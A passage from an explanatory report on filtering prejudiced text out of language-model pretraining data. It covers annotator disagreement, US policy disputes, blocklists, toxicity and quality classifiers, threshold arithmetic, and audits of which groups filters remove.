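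Majority voting helps cancel out careless mistakes. If each annotator independently flags 5% of harmless documents by accident, a majority of five will wrongly flag only about 0.1%. A developer could instead delete every document that at least one of the five flags. That would catch 67% of the coded insults but also delete 23% of harmless documents.

The alternative to a majority vote is to store every annotator's label. Sap and colleagues call majority votes inadequate for this task and suggest training models to predict how labels vary between individuals or groups. A filter could then estimate, for instance, that 20% of all annotators would object to a post, but 90% of those from the group the post is about.

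Keeping the disagreement is expensive, though, because five labels per document give only a rough estimate of how many people object. If the true share is 20%, five annotators will usually record 0%, 20% or 40%. Estimating the views of a small group requires several annotators from that group for every document, as well as personal information about them. A lone dissenter may also have clicked the wrong button, and the developer can't tell unless that person labels the same document again.

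The filter must eventually keep or delete each document. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is an easy way to record disagreement, but Stranisci and colleagues counted it as "unsafe" whenever they needed a yes-or-no answer. A developer who stores every label can put off deciding whose objection is enough to delete a document, and change that decision later without paying for new labels.

In their 2026 study, Stranisci and colleagues also asked their two annotators whether they would remove each sentence, and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. The two gave the same answer on removal for 85% of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.46 because both would have kept most sentences and so would have agreed on about 72% by chance. A developer can use the annotators' written reasons to see whether they understood a sentence differently or disagreed about which harm was worse. Better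 instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but when annotators disagree about the harms, somebody has to decide which one matters more.

### Choosing what to predict

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In a well-known case, American hospitals used a commercial program to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores for almost 50,000 patients at one hospital. The program did not use patients' race, yet Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

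The developer had chosen to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The cost records were accurate, and the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The program therefore treated lower spending as better health.

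Deleting records would not have helped, because none was wrong. If the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the patients it selected automatically, not 17.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Developers of text filters also have to choose what to measure. A toxicity classifier predicts how readers will react to a text, but the developer wants to know whether training on it will make the model more prejudiced. The classifier may give a high score to a memoir that quotes the abuse its author suffered, even if training on the memoir would do the model no harm. It may also give a low score to a polite essay arguing that women make poor engineers, which could teach the model a stereotype. Quality classifiers don't measure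 offence, but their developers have to choose which reference texts count as good.

The effect of one document on a trained model is very hard to measure, so developers will probably keep using substitutes such as toxicity. They can at least write down what they wanted to measure and collect examples where the substitute is wrong.

### The dispute over neutrality

Some people defend filtering as a way to correct distortions in web text. A small number of users can post a large amount of abuse, so web text is a poor sample of what people believe. It is also a poor guide to what is true, and a model may repeat a false claim about a group because the claim is common. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues write that toxic language mainly targets minority groups and can provoke violence against them. On this view, removing abuse and false claims makes the model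 more accurate and less harmful.

That argument works well for lies and abuse but less well for accurate text, such as pages that reflect how few women ran large companies in 2018. A developer who removes those pages has to defend the choice as fair or useful rather than as a correction of the facts.

Others object that filtering imposes an ideology. In his July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump argues that diversity, equity and inclusion puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. One of the order's three examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. None of the examples involves deleting training data, but the objection applies to deletion too, because a small group of employees decides what counts as prejudice and users rarely find out what those employees removed.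 Some researchers also have openly political aims. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues encourage developers to "shift power to the targets of oppression", an aim that many people would support but that isn't politically neutral.

The order itself depends on value judgements. Its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, which people of most political views would oppose. But it also includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People dispute whether those concepts describe something real, so requiring a model to avoid them would favour one side.

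A third position is that no selection is neutral, even deleting nothing. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, argue that AI companies' unseen decisions about sources are reshaping what people read. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to research showing that web crawlers can collect disproportionately from older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A developer who deletes nothing therefore keeps any imbalance the crawlers introduced.

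I find no step from that position to the conclusion that every selection is equally good, and the dispute is partly about facts.

Developers can test whether deleting certain text makes a model less accurate on questions with known answers, but no test can decide whether "Where is white history month?" is prejudice or opinion. In such cases, it matters more who decides and whether the people affected can learn of the decision and object to it.

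### Where the US rules stand

The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the nonpartisanship requirement by disclosing documents such as specifications and test results. A vendor that removes hateful text and publishes its definition of "hateful" could therefore argue that it complies, although the order doesn't mention filtering training data.

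In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model, system or data. Agencies may also ask about bias test results, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and changes made to comply with the laws of other governments, including US states. OMB exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

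The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened its own contract terms. According to the law blog Alston Privacy, a draft barred contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through training data. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, asked the agency not to penalise good-faith decisions about data that every developer has to make. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that large companies had complaints about the principles too.

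The version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy that took effect on 19 October 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

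The order remains in force. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon told purchasing staff in a memo of 20 October that compliance is mandatory and gave them model contract language, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A developer that sells to several agencies may therefore face different terms from each.

A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would apply to more than government purchases. In July 2026 the commission said that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may be breaking the law against unfair or deceptive business practices (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The proposal singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira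 (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reports that civil rights advocates fear federal policies like this will stop states from regulating discriminatory AI. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object instead that the government may not make itself the judge of truth. Their objection would apply equally if the government required companies to remove prejudice.

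### What disclosure laws reveal

California and the European Union require developers to publish some information about their training data. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" in 12 categories. These include the types and sources of data, whether it contains personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or filtered it. The law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training data.

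The disclosures so far reveal little. Orr cites OpenAI's, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Such a list doesn't show how a filter treated a particular group. Developers also have reasons to stay vague, since copyright holders are suing them over training data. xAI has challenged the California law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* warns that any similar law from Congress would probably face the same challenge.

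Orr's main criticism is that even a detailed list of contents would not explain why the developer chose them. He argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions and then document the process as if it had been orderly, which hides the points where they could have decided differently. In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed people who create datasets.

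A developer could truthfully report that it "filtered harmful content" without revealing how it defined harm, who the annotators were, what they knew about dialect or how it settled their disagreements. Explaining its reasons would not be enough, because the explanation could be vague or flattering. Outsiders could check more if developers published the written definition, the annotators' instructions, every annotator's label with identifying details removed, and a sample of the deleted documents. Speakers of a dialect could then check whether the filter had mistaken their greetings for abuse.

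## Choosing a filter and setting its threshold

The developer needs a filter that can process billions of documents at an affordable cost. Cheap filters use a document's words, the site it came from, or its similarity to labelled text, which are only rough indicators of prejudice. A large language model can apply a written definition more directly but costs much more to run. If the filter gives scores, the developer also has to set a threshold for removal. Because prejudiced documents are rare, a small change in that threshold can flag tens of thousands more harmless documents.

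### Word and address blocklists

A word blocklist deletes every document that contains a listed word. The best-documented case is C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a dataset built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that the researchers removed any page containing a word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

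The stock photography company Shutterstock had made that list to keep words out of its search suggestions. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* calls its contents subjective and gives the question that guided them: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A photo library loses little by not suggesting the word "sex", but a corpus that drops every page containing it also loses pages about medicine and law.

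Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion words (21%), so the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the others. The rule probably explains part of this, because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word, even if the rest of the page is harmless.

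The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, health, law or politics. Of the identities Dodge and colleagues checked, the list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. They read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but a sizeable minority were not, including pages about same-sex marriage.

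The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labeled African American English, 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it labeled White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues found that such classifiers also label song lyrics as African American English. Explicit lyrics contain many listed words, so 42% may overstate the loss of everyday speech. The list caused only part of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07% of the finished corpus and, judging by the removal rates, would have made up about 0.11% without the list.

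A blocklist also misses prejudice that uses ordinary words. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify a million pages from each of several corpora. The model labelled 2.2% of Common Crawl as harmful sexual content but only 0.5% of C4. For hate and violence, the figures were 0.2% and 0.3%. C4's other filters had removed many shopping pages, so the share of hateful pages could rise even if their number fell. Still, C4's blocklist, which is mostly sexual words, seems to have removed sexual content but little hate or violence.

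A longer list catches more unwanted text but also contains more words with two meanings. The word "zak", which can be an insult or simply mean a bag, was knowingly included in the list for *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model. Losing some harmless documents mattered less there because Fietje was already a trained model and needed only some extra Dutch text. Meanings also change over time. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports many uses of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, all referring to dogs or other animals. A developer can instead delete a document only if listed words make up a large share of it, a method used to remove pornographic spam from the multilingual corpus ROOTS. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text.

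Address blocklists exclude whole websites instead of matching words. Meta used them for its Llama 3 models, and they were also used to build the web corpus FineWeb. They take little compute, and they suit pornography because much of it sits on dedicated sites. They can also remove a forum dedicated to promoting racial hatred, but they can't remove one racist comment under a newspaper article without removing the newspaper's whole website.

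### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words annotators found offensive, then gives new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Unlike a blocklist, it can accept a listed word in a harmless sentence and catch an insult that isn't listed. It also reproduces its annotators' mistakes, such as wrongly flagging dialect as offensive, which Sap and colleagues measured.

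The best-known example is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit built for moderating comments. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. A Jigsaw manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to evaluate their models and to cut harmful training data.

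Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 29 of which used it to filter pretraining data. They describe several faults that matter for filtering. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so abuse further down a web page did not affect the score. It gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", to replies that argued against hatred and to reclaimed slurs. It also missed hatred that depends on background knowledge.

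Splitting a page into pieces solves the length problem, but using the highest score among them again makes long documents the most likely to be removed, as with the C4 list. Mendu and colleagues did this with blocks of 500 characters. If each harmless block independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a page with 20 blocks has an 18% chance of at least one.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The same threshold can therefore delete very different amounts of text from one year to the next. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and developers who filtered with it will then be unable to repeat their filtering. A classifier they can download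 and store avoids this problem, though it won't learn new slurs unless somebody retrains it.

### Quality classifiers

OpenAI trained the quality classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish reference texts from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from its published description. They trained it on 240 million words of reference text from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and 240 million words of random web pages from Common Crawl. The classifier uses counts of words and short phrases to estimate how likely a document is to come from the reference texts, and this estimate is the quality score. Since the random pages include good ones, a low score means only that a document doesn't resemble the reference texts.

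To see whose writing the filter scores highest, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values or quadrupling school size was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in the average score. A school in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points above one in an entirely rural county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

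Subject and style had more influence. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject or length, so part of the gap may come from what pupils in different places write about. Even then, the filter would still discard more of the rural pupils' articles.

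The score also doesn't track accuracy. News outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable did not score significantly higher than unreliable ones. A well-edited article full of false claims about immigrants can therefore pass while a pupil's account of her own family fails, so a quality filter is not a reliable way to reduce prejudice.

Developers use these filters because they often produce better models with the same amount of compute, but they also remove a lot of text. In the corpora that Mohri and colleagues tested, simple rules on features such as language and repetition left 13% of the text. Deduplication and a quality classifier then removed about five sixths of what remained. If a dialect scores slightly lower than mainstream English, filtering this heavily may remove more of it than any abuse filter would.

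### Filters that use a language model's judgement

Newer quality filters use a language model's scores instead of reference texts. For an Arabic model described in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), developers prompted a large model to rate the educational value of 100,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also uses a language model's scores, and models trained on its selection did better on eight common tasks than models trained on randomly chosen text. These filters still reflect value judgements, which now come from the wording of the prompt and whatever the large model learned about good writing.

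The same method works for harm, and it lets the developer define harm in plain language. Mendu and colleagues wrote a prompt called TTP that sorts pages into safe, "topical" and "toxic" for each of five kinds of harm. Topical pages, such as a history of race riots, discuss a harm without promoting it, and Mendu and colleagues want developers to keep them. The researchers ran the prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages labelled by TTP. In the table, precision and recall refer to toxic pages.

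| Filter | Tested against | Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Experts' labels | All | 80% | 51% |
| TTP | Experts' labels | All | 87% | 79% |
| TTP | Experts' labels | Sexual | 89% | 87% |
| TTP | Experts' labels | Hate and violence | 73% | 61% |
| HarmFormer | TTP's labels | All | 88% | 81% |
| HarmFormer | TTP's labels | Sexual | 92% | 88% |
| HarmFormer | TTP's labels | Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |

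Both new filters do worst on hate and violence, the category closest to prejudice. Mendu and colleagues trace many of the errors to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. The test also overstates HarmFormer's performance by counting it as correct whenever it repeats one of TTP's mistakes. The prompt worked well only on the model the researchers had tuned it for, and its recall fell from 79% to 23% on Google's Gemma 2.

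*Toxicity of the Commons* deals with books and newspapers that are out of copyright, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing toxicity classifier did badly on them, reacting to capital letters and to words like "army". Arnett and colleagues therefore had Meta's Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race or origin, gender, religion and disability. They then trained a small classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of the rated passages. Celadon took 5 minutes to process 100,000 passages on one graphics chip, and Llama took 205 minutes. At those speeds, a billion passages would take Celadon about five weeks and Llama almost four years.

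Celadon's accuracy was 98.5% for prejudice about disability, which Arnett and colleagues call misleading. About 98% of the passages scored 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would have done almost as well. On a measure that accounts for how rare higher scores are, accuracy was 70% to 75% for the five categories. These figures measure Celadon's agreement with Llama, whose ratings the researchers had checked against people's ratings on only 15 passages.

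Celadon's thresholds are deliberately lenient, because historical text is scarce and the ratings already tended to be oversensitive. Its five scores add up to a total between 0 and 15, and only passages with 7 or more count as toxic. A passage that openly promotes hatred of one race and calls for violence, but touches on nothing else, therefore gets 3 + 3 = 6 and counts as "mild". A developer who cares most about extreme hatred of a single group would do better to use the highest score than the sum.

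### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

Even a filter with good test results can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 documents are prejudiced, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, meaning that it flags 5% of harmless documents. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 prejudiced documents. It also flags 5% of the other 990,000, which is 49,500. Of the 58,500 documents it flags, only 15% are prejudiced. In general,

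precision = *pR* / [*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

where *p* is the share of prejudiced documents, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. When *p* is small, *F* dominates. To make even half of the flagged documents prejudiced at 90% recall, the developer would have to bring the false positive rate down from 5% to about 0.9%.

Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate. These invented but plausible figures show what happens to the same million documents:

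| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Prejudiced documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97% | 15% | 9,700 | 148,500 | 6% |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.2% | 5,000 | 1,980 | 72% |

Any choice of threshold accepts the loss of some harmless documents for each prejudiced one removed, even if the developer never calculates the ratio. Comparing neighbouring rows shows how that ratio changes as the threshold falls. Lowering it from very high to high removes 2,000 more prejudiced documents and 7,920 more harmless ones, or about 4 harmless documents for each prejudiced one. The next step down removes about 20 harmless documents for each prejudiced one, and the last step removes 141.

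The share of useful documents lost also varies between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the documents are in one dialect, and prejudice is as common in them as in the rest. Suppose also that the false positive rate at the low threshold is 10% for the dialect instead of 5%.

| | Dialect | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Prejudiced documents removed | 180 | 8,820 |
| Harmless documents removed | 1,980 | 48,510 |
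| Share of documents removed | 10.8% | 5.9% |
| Precision | 8% | 15% |

Precision for the whole corpus falls only from 15.4% to 15.1%, so a developer who checks only that figure won't notice the disparity. A doubled rate is also a mild assumption, since the classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained had false positive rates about five times as high for African American English. If the high threshold has rates of 2% and 1%, the dialect's rate is still double, but it loses 396 harmless documents instead of 1,980.

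The classifier's precision may be lower on real corpora than in the example. If 0.2% of pages are hateful, as Mendu and colleagues estimate for Common Crawl, its precision falls to about 3.5%. Perspective's scores can be misread in the same way, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a test set that was half toxic. If 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 were toxic in that set, only about 8% of texts with that score would be toxic in a corpus where 1% of all texts are toxic.

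Published precision figures have this problem too. Roughly a third of the pages in the experts' test of TTP were toxic, compared with the 4% that TTP found in Common Crawl. The test implies a false positive rate of about 6%, which would make precision on Common Crawl around 35% instead of 87%. The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pages for the test. The published results don't show how much higher, so the developer has to run the filter on a random sample of their own corpus and read what it flags.

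Using two filters in a row can improve precision. Suppose a classifier that takes little compute flags 58,500 documents, and a language model then checks only those. If the model correctly confirms 90% of the prejudiced documents and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones, 8,100 prejudiced and 4,950 harmless documents remain, and precision rises from 15% to 62%. Arnett and colleagues use this approach, with Celadon selecting the passages that Llama then examines. The gain is smaller if both filters make the same mistakes. For example, both could easily misclassify a news report that quotes a racist speech.

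### Whether to favour recall

Some researchers accept low precision to miss as little unwanted text as possible. They argue mainly that what a model has learned is hard to remove. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. When they retrained their largest models on medical text, the unlearned model recovered its medical ability with one-thirteenth as much text as the model trained on the most thoroughly filtered data. They also found that a low threshold can make up for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all of the unwanted text and most, but not all, of the related harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless material from what remains.

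An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) went further in this direction. To study how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, the researchers used a keyword filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced those documents with others from the remaining corpus. The resulting models did about as well on tests of general ability as models trained on unfiltered data, but the researchers call their filter unsuitable for real products.

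Neither experiment concerned prejudice, and the argument applies poorly to it. A model trained without medical text has few other ways to learn medicine, but it also learns prejudice from ordinary sentences, so removing the last few abusive pages helps less. A large model can learn from the remaining text only if there is enough of it. There may be enough for biology, but probably not for African American Language, which was already rare before filtering. A test of general ability could easily miss the loss of a dialect.

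Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still recognise medical text, and suggest that this was because its words were unfamiliar. Abusive text mostly uses words that the model has learned from other text, so unfamiliarity does not help the model recognise it.

A high threshold is therefore the better default for prejudice, especially as the annotators in the study by Stranisci and colleagues would have kept most of what filters flagged. A developer can still make exceptions, such as deleting a website devoted to racial hatred, since this removes almost no harmless text. With filters that score each kind of harm separately, like HarmFormer and Celadon, a developer can also set a low threshold for calls to violence and a high one for rudeness.

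### Removing words instead of documents

False positives would discard less useful data if the filter removed a few words instead of a whole page. Rathi and Radford built such a filter for medical text. They used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They labeled a token "medical" if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule captures whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than only the technical word. Because this procedure is too slow for a full corpus, they used its labels to train a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token.

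They tried two ways of using the result. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a neutral marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. Both methods keep the rest of the page. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage than filtering documents to the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. In the largest models, replacing tokens set back medical learning as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would, compared with 30-fold for deleting documents.

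Rathi and Radford tested the method on areas of knowledge, not on prejudice. It looks most promising for text that quotes abuse. A memoir could stay in the corpus while the model skips the insults it quotes. If the filter wrongly flagged a dialect word, the training data would lose that word instead of the whole page.

But much prejudice is expressed without any particular words that a filter could remove. Every word in "women make poor engineers" is harmless on its own, and hiding "women" or "poor" would leave a sentence that is meaningless or possibly worse. Neutralising the word "women's" was not enough for Amazon's recruiting tool either. Removing a quoted insult could also make a rebuttal hard to follow, so the model would learn less about why the insult was wrong.

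Developers already redact some kinds of text within documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automatic filters that remove or redact unwanted content, including sensitive personal data, throughout a language model's pretraining corpus. A phone number is easier to redact than a stereotype because software can recognise its format and the surrounding sentence usually still makes sense without it.

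## Measuring whom a filter removes

A developer can find out whom a filter removes by running it on a sample of the data before training a model. This takes little compute compared with training, and the result comes early enough to change the filter or its threshold. Counting what the filter removes is fairly simple, but it is harder to tell whether a difference between groups comes from the filter's mistakes or from what people write about those groups.

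### How to audit a filter

An audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of documents from the data as it stands just before the filter runs. The sample has to be large, because most filters for abuse remove very little. If a filter removes 0.5% of documents, a sample with 5,000 documents about a group will contain about 25 removals, and chance alone could make that 15 or 35.
2. Find out which groups each document mentions, or who wrote it.
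3. Run the filter and save every score, so that it is possible to compare several thresholds later.
4. Calculate what share of each group's documents the filter removes.
5. Ask people to read a random sample of the removed documents from each group and decide which were harmless, using the developer's written definition of prejudice.

Researchers can measure how much a filter affects a group by counting the removed texts that mention the group or the removed texts that its members wrote. The two counts can differ, since a filter might keep newspaper articles about gay couples but remove blogs by gay men who use reclaimed slurs. Mentions are easier to count because software can search for names and words such as "Nigerian" or "transgender", whereas authors rarely say on the page which groups they belong to.

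Documents from the same website also tend to resemble each other. If one site repeats the same advertisement on 300 pages, a filter will treat all 300 alike, so the developer learns about one text rather than 300. Resampling whole websites is therefore a safer way to estimate the margin of error.

### Why a higher removal rate does not prove a mistake

Even an accurate filter will remove more documents about groups that attract more abuse. If *p* is the share of a group's documents that are prejudiced, *R* the filter's recall and *F* its false positive rate, then

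removal rate = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The rate can be high because either *p* or *F* is high. Suppose a filter with 80% recall runs on 10,000 documents about each of two groups and 10,000 other documents.

| | Group A | Group B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced documents | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Prejudiced documents removed | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Harmless documents removed | 180 | 784 | 196 |
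| Removal rate | 9.8% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Precision | 82% | 17% | 45% |

The filter removes documents about groups A and B at almost the same rate. It is no more likely to remove a harmless document about group A than any other harmless document, but it is four times as likely to remove one about group B. The false positive rate can distinguish between the two explanations, but precision cannot, because it also depends on how much abuse there is. Precision is much higher for group A than for the others, even though the filter wrongly removes harmless documents at the same rate in both.

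The developer can estimate the false positive rate by reading only the removed documents. If the filter removed 9.4% of documents about group B, and readers find that 83% of those were harmless, then it removed harmless documents equal to 7.8% of all documents about the group (9.4% × 83%). This is close to the true false positive rate of 8% because nearly all documents about the group were harmless. Reading 300 removed documents per group gives the share that were harmless to within about 6 percentage points.

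Another method is to run the filter on text that people have judged harmless, so that every flag is a mistake. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected from subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts 3,405 sentences judged harmless that contain queer slang. Hate speech detectors rated slang from African American and Latin American communities as more toxic than other queer slang. If the annotators judged the sentences correctly, the difference can't be due to one set containing more abuse. The developer should repeat such a test at several thresholds. *How AI Fails* (2025), which describes a teaching tool, plots a toxicity model's false positive rate on posts in African American and standard English. The rate is higher for African American English at every threshold.

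A stricter comparison uses the same sentence and changes only the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 test sentences. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the harmless sentence templates that HateCheck uses for all seven of its groups, the model's error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others. There were only 96 of these templates, so the remaining difference amounts to three or four sentences.

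Most of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. They accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people. Those flags were still mistakes, but swapping the group can't reveal them, because a slur for one group has no exact equivalent for another. The swap shows whether a filter reacts to a group's name. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports this problem in commercial moderation services from Google and Microsoft, which tend to flag neutral sentences that contain identity words. To test whether a filter reacts to how members of a group write, the developer needs harmless text by those members.

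The swap can also uncover abuse that a filter misses. Wang and Song found that another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but counted the sentence as hateful when it was about trans people. A filter built on this model would remove fewer sentences about women, and a developer who looked only at removal rates might see that as a good sign. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, and it made the model miss more abuse of immigrants, whom the definition did not list.

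### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit a filter only if they have both the filter and the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight types of methods for keeping out harmful text. Some developers take text only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or from pages that Reddit users have recommended. Others use quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists, lists of banned websites or human reviewers. The eighth type is a safety policy that the developer mentions but doesn't explain in enough detail for anyone to repeat.

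The reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a filtering method. Most developers had not released the code needed to repeat their filtering. The report on Google's Gemma says only that the company used rules and classifiers to filter the data "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances".

In their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier see developers becoming less open about filtering. Developers of the earliest models mostly ignored harmful text. After researchers drew attention to the problem around 2021, some developers published their filters and data, but later ones put more effort into post-training and disclosed less about filtering. Only one team in the survey, the makers of the open corpus Dolma, had checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English. The newest models in the survey date from 2024,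 so we can't tell from it whether disclosure has improved since. A developer that keeps its filter secret could still publish the group totals from its own audit.

### Which named people the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender, birthplace and ethnic group. This gave an average of 128,025 mentions per sample. They grouped the people by gender and as either "Western" or "post-colonial", a category that roughly covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

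The filters were two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. The Shutterstock list is the one used for C4, and Hatebase contains mostly racist and misogynist terms. Profanity-check is a free toxicity classifier. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
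| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
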